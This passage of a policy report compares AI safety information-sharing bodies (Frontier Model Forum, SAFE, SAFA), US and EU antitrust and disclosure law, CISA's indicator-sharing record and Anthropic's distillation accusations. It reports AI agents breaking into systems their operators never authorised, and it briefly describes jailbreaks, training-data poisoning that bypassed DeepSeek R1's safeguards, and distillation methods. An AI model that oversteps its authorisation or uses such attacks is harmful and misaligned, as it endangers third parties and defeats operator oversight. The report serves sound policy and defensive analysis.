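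When the founders launched the Forum, they opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and are willing to contribute to joint work. The first test is fairly objective. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum made this definition broader than the current state of the art to include more organisations. xAI and several Chinese developers would very probably meet this test, though they may not have applied. But whoever judges "a strong commitment to safety" has plenty of room to refuse a company, for good reasons or bad ones.

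The Forum hasn't said whether the other frontier companies it hopes to bring in would become full members or only sign the agreement. A company that signed without joining would presumably have no seat on the board and no say in changes to the rules that bind it. The Forum is also exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. That would change the arrangement more than adding companies would, because a company may hesitate to describe a dangerous capability to a body that could later regulate it.

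### SAFE: many contributors and one collection point

The Open Secure AI Alliance's draft for SAFE concentrates on incidents, particularly those in which an AI agent (a system that acts on other computers by itself) does something its operator never authorised. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, among others, wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face had a reason to be interested because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems the month before.

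Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes draft rules that would apply if, for example, an AI agent that a bank uses for purchasing got into a supplier's private database. The bank would have to tell the supplier as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days "when appropriate" and report on repairs within 90 days. Meanwhile, it would preserve the agent's instructions, its actions, and the permissions and credentials it held. The draft also says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so the bank would have to report the incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

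Some near misses count too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks these will be the most valuable reports. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that nobody ever publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. The Frontier Model Forum worries that early deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume someone has already found the cause. The staged deadlines partly address this, because the bank's first report need not explain why the agent misbehaved.

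SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts from pilots and others who have seen something go wrong. An NVIDIA executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software that records an AI agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison conflates two parts of aviation safety. NASA's system relies on voluntary reports, while crash investigators have legal powers to demand flight recorders. SAFE would seek the detailed recordings but would have to rely on companies to hand them over. It also offers companies no formal safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect them from liability for what they disclose. NVIDIA's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but it is easier for companies to support a proposal before they have anything embarrassing to report.

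The Linux Foundation adds that SAFE would respect members' existing contracts. That is probably unavoidable, but if the bank's contract with the agent's developer forbids the bank from disclosing how the agent works, the contract may override the duty to report.

Under the draft principles, the governing body would represent stakeholders from across the AI industry, and no single vendor or industry segment would control the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The summaries don't cover who would choose the governors. This matters because NVIDIA launched the alliance and sells chips to much of the industry, and other members may be reluctant to vote against their main supplier even if it has only one vote in 120.

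Members of the Forum share reports with one another. Under SAFE, as Axios describes it, the full confidential report goes to SAFE, which looks for recurring failures and recommends security controls. If it works that way, most of the alliance's members would never see another company's raw report. The earlier calculation about circle size would then give a more favourable result than it would for 120, because only the sender, the victim and SAFE would hold the secret. A spy inside an ordinary member would gain little, although one on SAFE's staff could read every report.

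### SAFA: a FINRA without the law behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are considering something closer to a regulator. The Straits Times traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a mostly industry-funded body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The three companies were discussing it before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

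Their model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. FINRA has two advantages that the plan for SAFA lacks. US brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. And a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes SAFA as a body without government oversight. No law would require companies to join, so a company that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models.

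The companies had wanted federal backing, but Stan relays that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李 of The Information's reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

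According to that account, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should also test models itself. Some of them think that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this work, lacks the resources to keep up. If SAFA ran its own tests, it might need access to unreleased models from several rivals at once, and would become an obvious target. It would hold few secrets if it only wrote standards.

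Membership is also undecided. The planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models pass a threshold that SAFA would set. It is unclear how a voluntary body would apply its standards to a company that never joined. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on design choices, most of which the planners had still not made two months later.

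The companies had made more progress on finding candidates. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) relays that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. An outside chief executive would help, but would still depend on the three companies for money.

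Some news aggregators reported that SAFA launched in October 2026, but stronger sources haven't confirmed it. An Axios article from early December, which the Lebanese site Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reviews what the laboratories had said and signed since September and doesn't mention SAFA. It is safest to assume that SAFA remained a plan.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is separate from SAFA, though the two are easy to confuse. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to act on the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in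 *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies are to hire the auditors by the end of December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If they keep to this timetable, they will probably have chosen their auditors before SAFA exists to certify any.

### Who admits, who sees, who investigates, who expels

Four questions bring out how much each design leaves open.

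| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (draft) | SAFA (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members? | Three published criteria; who applies them isn't public | Participation open to many kinds of organisation; no gatekeeper named in the summaries | Undecided |
| Who sees what? | Member firms see reports in three categories; which staff isn't public | SAFE sees full reports, victims receive notice, the public gets some accounts and guidance | Undecided; depends on whether SAFA runs its own tests |
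| Who investigates a breach of the rules? | Not public | SAFE analyses AI incidents; no investigator of members named in the summaries | Certified auditors might; powers not set out |
| Who can expel? | Not public | No one named in the summaries | Not set out |

The designers have given far more thought to what goes into the exchange than to what happens when a member abuses it. Suppose the translation jailbreak turns up on a criminal website a week after company A reported it to the Forum. Company A or any of the five recipients may have leaked it, or the criminals may have found it independently. Someone would have to read all six competitors' access records to compare who opened the report and when. The Forum's staff haven't said that they have the right to do that. If they don't, each company would investigate itself and could report that it found nothing even if it was the source of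 the leak.

Expelling a member would be awkward even with good evidence. The Forum's board consists of the members' own representatives, so the accused company would probably be judged by its competitors, who might be too willing to expel it. Some of them may also be its investors. The expulsion rule, if there is one, isn't public, but suppose it required votes from two thirds of the other members, or four of the five. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, so if Anthropic were the accused, its two investors could block the vote by themselves. An outside arbitrator would remove the problem, but one more person would then read the reports.

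SAFE would face a milder version of this problem. It is meant to promote learning rather than blame or enforcement, which should encourage companies to admit mistakes. That approach doesn't help with a member that lies, or one that joined to find out which weaknesses other companies haven't fixed. An exchange can forgive accidents and still punish betrayal, but it needs a separate procedure for each, and the published summaries describe only the one for accidents.

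### The charge that the large laboratories are forming a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Gomez has an interest in this dispute because Cohere competes with the companies he accuses. But Cohere also helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, which suggests he doesn't oppose all cooperation.

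Others share parts of his suspicion. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. In a hypothetical example, a $5 million annual audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 5% at one that earns $100 million. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has warned of a "moat" that keeps competitors out. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, even though Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the accord. According to the Chinese account, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that new bodies of this kind solve much, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public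 worry.

The three companies don't seem to have replied to Gomez directly. Their best answer is that they asked for public rules before they planned private ones, and are still asking. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote. Companies that wanted a private cartel would have little reason to ask Congress to regulate them. This answers part of the charge, since elected politicians would write the rules, but it doesn't answer Sacks's point, because a law can burden small companies as heavily as a private standard can.

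"Cartel" usually means competitors that agree to fix prices or limit what they sell. The Forum's agreement, as published, does neither, and a warning about a jailbreak doesn't restrict anyone's output. But the Forum's closed membership still has a commercial effect, because six companies learn of weaknesses that Cohere has to discover for itself. The word applies better to SAFA, where three companies would set the standards and the threshold that determines which of their competitors must meet them. It applies best to an agreement among laboratories to slow down together, which would limit output whatever the motive. Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver for such an agreement.

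SAFA could address much of Gomez's complaint if it published its admission criteria, gave smaller developers seats on its board and let an outsider hear appeals. But discretion over admission also protects against spies. A consortium that can refuse an applicant without giving reasons can keep out a front company as easily as an unwelcome competitor. If it has to explain every refusal, it tells the people behind the front company what to change before reapplying.

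## Legal analysis: what competition law and disclosure law allow

Gomez used "cartel" as an accusation, but running a cartel is also a crime in the United States, and people have gone to prison for it. Companies that share safety findings therefore need to know what the law allows. Lawyers can explain the rules and predict which arguments a court might accept, but they have to argue largely by analogy from sports leagues, casinos and cybersecurity, because courts have had almost no chance to apply these rules to AI safety.

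### Outright bans and case-by-case weighing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, meaning that they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

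Those benefits have to be benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe buildings. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Their case would be stronger if they could show that the agreement gives customers a better product.

Suppose company A tells company B about a phrase that defeats both companies' filters. B repairs its filter, its customers get a safer product, and the two companies compete as hard as before. If A instead tells B that it won't release its next model until June, B, which had planned to rush out a cheap model in March, can take its time and charge more. Customers are worse off, even though neither company promised the other anything. Swapping price plans has the same effect.

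There are two reasons to leave the date out of a safety report. Antitrust lawyers fear that rivals who know each other's plans will compete too little, and models of AI races suggest that close rivals might compete too hard.

Sharing information through an intermediary can still create antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July appeals court ruling that revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels. The hotels had allegedly fed current, private data on prices and occupancy into the same software, and the court held that this could plausibly support a claim of unlawful agreement. Another appeals court had dismissed a similar case about Las Vegas a year earlier. A consortium that collected its members' launch plans would run a similar risk, regardless of what its own staff did with them.

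The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, and a private party that wins normally collects three times its loss. A company may therefore still be sued over conduct that the government approves of.

### Pauses, divided markets and sensitive details

Felstead gives most attention to agreements to pause development because they look most like limits on output. He takes four versions from a proposal by Alaga and Schuett. Under that proposal, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models.

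| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Companies promise one another to pause | Considerable; a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor to pause when any company's model fails | Serious, though objective tests would help the defence |
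| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Companies that use a shared auditor could borrow an argument from college sports. Teams have to agree on rules to have a game to sell, so the Supreme Court has weighed such rules case by case. The analogy seems weak for AI, since companies already sell models without any agreement to pause. A pause written into law, which Amodei suggested to Congress in November, is legally safer than one the companies arrange themselves, partly for the reason given in the last row of the table.

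A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise a competition law problem. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

Market allocation is a smaller danger. Two laboratories cannot legally agree that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers, even to avoid duplicated effort. They can probably divide up safety research, with one studying pathogens and the other hacking, for example, as long as both remain free to sell whatever they like. Price fixing can also look well-intentioned, as when companies agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more testing.

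Felstead thinks most safety work, including sharing incident reports and testing one another's models, would probably survive a challenge. The hardest case is access to unreleased models, because a tester from a rival company learns what the product can do and can guess when it will launch, even if nobody mentions a date. Using an outside tester, or staff who have no part in product decisions, would reduce that problem.

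### The withdrawn guidelines and what remains

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered research that at least three independent efforts could replace. The leading AI companies would rarely have qualified for either zone, so their main loss is the agencies' explanation of how they assess collaborations.

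Companies can still get some guidance from the antitrust agencies. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement saying that properly designed exchanges of technical cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, but not for discussing release timing or the pace of development. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue over the proposed conduct. The department may decline to answer or later change its position.

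The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research contracts, and partners that notify the government in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint work on red-teaming methods would probably qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* both argue that it offers only partial protection to companies that want to slow down together.

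Felstead proposes four changes:

- Congress could amend the research Act to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about "frontier model risk". The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill, which would still let the government seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct.
- The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research.
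- The Justice Department could invite laboratories to request business reviews.

The first two would bind private plaintiffs, while companies could use the last two only to learn what the government plans to do. The second is the most useful for a body like the Frontier Model Forum, because it covers exchanging warnings without also permitting a joint slowdown of uncertain length. But companies would be tempted to stretch the broad phrase "assistance relating to a frontier model risk".

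### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The draft bill copies an exemption that already exists for cybersecurity. Under the 2015 Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", or help one another deal with a cyber threat. They must do so to counter a threat to an information system or to the information on it. The Act doesn't permit price fixing, market allocation or exchanges about future competitive plans.

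Congress wrote the Act with computer break-ins in mind, so it fits some AI safety reports much better than others. The table is an interpretation of the Act's wording, not a summary of court rulings.

| What a company shares | Is it exempt? |
|---|---|
| Traces of an attempt to steal model weights | Yes |
| Signs that an intruder altered training data | Yes |
| Poisoned text that someone posted on public websites | Unclear, because nobody broke in |
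| A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over another user's files | Probably |
| A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give weapons advice | Doubtful |
| A finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen | No |
| The release date of the next model | No |

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a real case in which a researcher planted malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. The researcher only published the text, which DeepSeek collected, although one could call this an attack on the integrity of DeepSeek's system.

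The Act's coverage of the weapons jailbreak is doubtful for a different reason. The jailbreak endangers people outside the system, while the chatbot's computers keep working and nobody steals any data. The Act's definition of a cyber threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which may describe many jailbreaks and some distillation. Dangerous-capability findings fall furthest outside the Act, although they are among the most important things the Forum's members share. A court would therefore apply the ordinary rules to sharing them, which isn't automatically illegal. Under those rules, a bare warning about a pathogen should carry fairly low legal risk.

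MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Act was due to expire in September 2025 and that Congress has extended it through 11 December 2026. The exemption will end after that date unless Congress acts again. The Act has already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but in July the Senate voted against starting debate on its own version. Senator Rand Paul also insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

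### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's essay of 12 September asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Amodei and Lehane may have had different conversations in mind. Existing law broadly allows companies to discuss threats and tests, but Amodei also wanted them to coordinate the pace of development, which is much closer to an agreement to limit output.

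FTC chairman Ferguson argued that companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time are asking for protection from new competitors. Mondaq quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under President Biden, also thought existing law was sufficient. Kanter said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

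The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, then running its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He also said that any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. On 7 October, however, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such a slowdown needs special protection. Neither agency appears to have granted an exemption or issued new guidance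 by then.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down by itself (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case may therefore depend on whether several chief executives who publicly endorse the same essay have made an agreement. Courts generally require more than similar behavior by rivals to prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence of a private commitment.

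The lawsuit is good evidence for Amodei's position, because no assurance from Ferguson or Woodward could have prevented it. Only Congress can take away a private party's right to sue under the Sherman Act. But the suit challenges an alleged slowdown, so we can infer little from it about the legal risk of sharing a jailbreak.

### The European Union

Companies that operate in Europe must also follow EU competition law, which covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a European Commission official's view that exchanging information can be enough for a case even without a formal agreement. The official was discussing pricing algorithms, but the principle would also apply to launch plans. The EU exempts some joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%. A US waiver would not change these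 rules, so a consortium with European business would still have to keep commercial plans out of its reports.

### Reporting duties and lawsuits

A company's duty to report an incident to a regulator usually arises from the incident itself, whether or not the company tells its competitors, though its lawyers may also worry that telling a competitor will create the duty. The EU's AI Act imposes reporting requirements on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a California law passed in 2025 generally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

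Sharing information about an incident makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance. If company A tells five rivals on 3 March that its agent broke into another firm's server, it creates five dated records that it knew by then. A regulator could compare that date with the date of the official report, and an injured customer's lawyer could demand the records in court.

The recipient of a warning takes a risk too. Suppose B receives a warning about a jailbreak, does nothing for four months, and someone then uses the jailbreak to hurt people. B would have been better off in court if it had never read the warning. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer not to receive warnings, even though a company always gains from receiving information in the economists' models. One remedy is for B to promptly record what it did about each warning, which is also good security practice.

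The 2015 Act removes some of these fears. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and it bars the government from using a company's threat indicators to regulate that company's lawful activities. The Act doesn't excuse the underlying incident or a company's failure to fix a known weakness. Reports that fall outside the Act, such as findings about pathogens, get none of this protection. A contract between consortium members can't bind a regulator or an injured outsider.

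### Has legal doubt stopped anyone from sharing?

Felstead writes that laboratories are avoiding deeper cooperation because they fear legal, financial and reputational damage, but he doesn't name any project that a company abandoned. Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer guidance. This shows that it was worried, but it may have shared information anyway.

There is better evidence of delay, since the Frontier Model Forum's agreement took a year to draw up. Some of that time would have been needed under any law, because six competitors also had to agree on what to exchange. Legal caution may also have kept useful subjects out of the agreement, but the Forum hasn't published the drafts that might show this.

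Companies have already cooperated a good deal without an exemption. The Forum's members signed their agreement. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Lehane described weeks of talks among three rivals. These examples show that legal doubt doesn't stop all sharing, but they can't show how much more companies would have shared without it. Outsiders can't count the exchanges that lawyers advised against, because the advice is confidential and the exchanges never happened.

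Before the latest extension of the 2015 Act, industry groups and federal officials warned that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing information (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). An ISAC could test that by comparing the number and detail of the reports it received before, during and after each past lapse. A sharp drop during the lapses would be evidence that legal protection encourages sharing, at least for cybersecurity. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the warnings are untested predictions from people who want the law renewed.

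### Proposals for an AI-ISAC

Several proposals would give the government a formal role in information sharing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI-ISAC, through which frontier developers and national security agencies would share threat intelligence with each other. The agencies may know which foreign group is preparing an attack, while the companies see the strange account activity or the poisoned data, and neither can easily connect the two alone.

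The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI-ISAC under the department, but with a larger circle that would include critical infrastructure such as power and water. The earlier reasoning about circle size implies that an unrepaired weakness should be disclosed only to a few laboratories and agencies, and that thousands of utilities should receive only finished warnings. An AI-ISAC could run both circles, with members of the smaller one deciding when a warning is ready for the larger.

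The AI-ISAC was still a recommendation when Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026. Setting it up wouldn't by itself protect members from lawsuits or competition law. They would have to rely on the 2015 Act, which suits the hacking and data tampering that most concern Banerjee and Aarne but leaves out most findings about dangerous capabilities. The department could open the centre even if the Act lapsed, but members would then share information without the Act's protection.

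## What the records of working exchanges show

The Department of Homeland Security, which would host an AI-ISAC, has run an exchange between companies and government agencies since 2016. It launched the exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), to meet a requirement of the 2015 Act, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) operates it. AIS is free and voluntary. A member that spots a malicious internet address or a phishing email can send the details in a format that other members' computers read automatically. CISA removes the sender's name and passes this "indicator" on to the others.

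The Act also required inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, to report on the sharing every two years, so AIS has a long public record that includes its failures. ISACs are private bodies without that duty, and the results for AIS may not apply to them. Members of an ISAC often know one another, while AIS connects companies, state governments, federal agencies and foreign partners that may have little in common. In that respect AIS is closer to the large consortium at NIST than to the Frontier Model Forum.

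### Many receivers and few senders

Only 2 of the 188 participants in the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program sent the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) any cyber threat indicators in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did so in 2018. The figures come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

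Free-riding would explain this, and AIS makes it easy. Recipients don't learn who sent an indicator, so members get no credit for sending one or blame for withholding one. There were also practical reasons. Some members had incompatible file formats, and others wanted training in how to send information back. CISA had no dedicated staff for the programme, and the programme's manager spent half her time on AIS in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

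The later figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Two organisations account for most of the fall in 2022 and the recovery in 2024. In 2022 the largest contributor, a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general's 2024 audit attributed the withdrawal to "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from the agency's own system into AIS. The agency apparently left because it didn't trust the connection, although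 nobody has named the agency or described the problem.

In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and that year it supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed, which is open to all participants. Without the platform, that feed would have held about 545,000 indicators, compared with 514,000 the year before. The totals in the table also probably count many indicators twice, because an indicator can appear in both the public feed and a separate feed for federal agencies.

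The drop in participants is harder to explain. The 2024 audit faulted CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022, and the auditors never learned why because they couldn't interview its senior leaders. But half the members had already left by the end of 2021, so they must have left for other reasons.

### What members thought of the information

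Poor information may have been one of those reasons. For the 2020 audit, DHS OIG consulted 17 participants (10 federal agencies and 7 private organisations). Eleven complained that the indicators lacked context, and six had to fill the gaps from other sources. A security team can't tell from an internet address alone, for example, whether it belongs to a spy, a criminal or an innocent company with a hijacked server. Only five participants called the programme effective or helpful. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when membership was near its height.

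For the 2025 audit, the inspectors asked 135 participants for their views on AIS. Ten replied, all of them private organisations, and those the inspectors interviewed found it useful. Members who reply are likely to think better of the service than those who have lost interest, so the ten replies are weak evidence of general satisfaction. The 2020 sample was also small, but it included agencies as well as companies.

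The intelligence community's inspector general compiled findings from auditors covering seven parts of the government on why organisations hold back information. According to the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), some federal agencies preferred to share only with other agencies, or had rules that confined sharing to their own sector. Companies received so much material that they developed "information-sharing fatigue". A Treasury office reported that some warnings arrived weeks or months after the attackers became active.

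The Justice Department added that some companies feared trouble with regulators if they cooperated with law enforcement, and that some thought sharing might raise antitrust problems. By the start of the review period, the 2015 Act had already exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law for seven years. Cautious companies might therefore stay silent for years even if AI safety information were exempted too. This evidence is second-hand, though, because government officials were describing what companies believe, and they didn't estimate how many believe it. As for the fear of law enforcement, senior prosecutors couldn't recall any case in which information shared under the Act had served as evidence, but the department doesn't keep count.

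CISA now attaches its own score to each indicator so that recipients can filter out the doubtful ones. In September 2024 it began a new strategy to recruit participants and measure quality, but the auditors still considered the recruitment problem unsolved a year later. CISA has also stopped sending classified indicators to a small group of infrastructure companies, because it decided the results didn't justify the expense. It sent them 2,315 in 2023 and none in 2024.

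AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants, though some pass the information on to others. CISA planned to finish weighing those costs against the benefits by the end of June 2026.

AIS shows that member and message counts are poor measures of success. Membership rose by 142% between 2016 and 2018, but nearly all the new members only received indicators. In 2024 the number of indicators rose almost tenfold, mostly because of one new member.

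### What the Frontier Model Forum reports about its first year

The Frontier Model Forum has no outside auditor who publishes figures like these. Its *Progress Update* reports that members "successfully shared" the kinds of information their agreement covers, such as vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no example of a shared finding about a dangerous capability, the category in which secrecy matters most and members have the most to lose by admitting what they found.

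The members have also used the exchange to work on dual-use prompts, questions about subjects such as biology or hacking that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. They have drafted guidance on how models should answer and built test data to go with it. The companies had to agree on what a good answer looks like, which goes beyond passing on warnings.

| What the Forum claims | What an outsider can check |
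|---|---|
| Members have shared the information the agreement covers | Partly: OpenAI has confirmed that it shares information about distillation |
| The reports helped members make their models safer | Very little, without examples or measurements from before and after |
| The exchange is secure and confidential | Only a failure, and only if someone discovers and discloses it |
| Members developed guidance and test data for dual-use prompts | The material itself, if the Forum publishes it |
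| The Forum will try sharing with companies outside its membership | New participants could confirm it |

A body that depends on its members' fees and goodwill is unlikely to announce that some of them send no reports. The Forum may be doing much better than AIS, since its members are few, have expert staff and face similar attacks. But they may just as easily rely on one contributor for most reports. The Forum could show whether they do by publishing how many reports it handled and what share came from the largest contributor, without naming anyone.

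### The shared response to distillation

The best-documented case of sharing among the Forum's members concerns adversarial distillation, which means training one model on another's answers against the owner's terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers.

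| Laboratory | Exchanges | Some of Anthropic's grounds for the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Technical traces; timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods and timing; details that led to specific researchers |

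According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished response, which made good training material. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide the training of another model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

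Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but the post presents its conclusions rather than the logs behind them. The logs would contain customers' data and might help distillers avoid detection, so Anthropic had reason to be careful. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. That is better support than Anthropic's word alone, though the post doesn't name those companies.

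Many of the 24,000 accounts Anthropic counted may not have been used solely for distillation. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers who had no interest in training a model. If Anthropic's total includes those accounts, most of the 24,000 belonged to that reseller.

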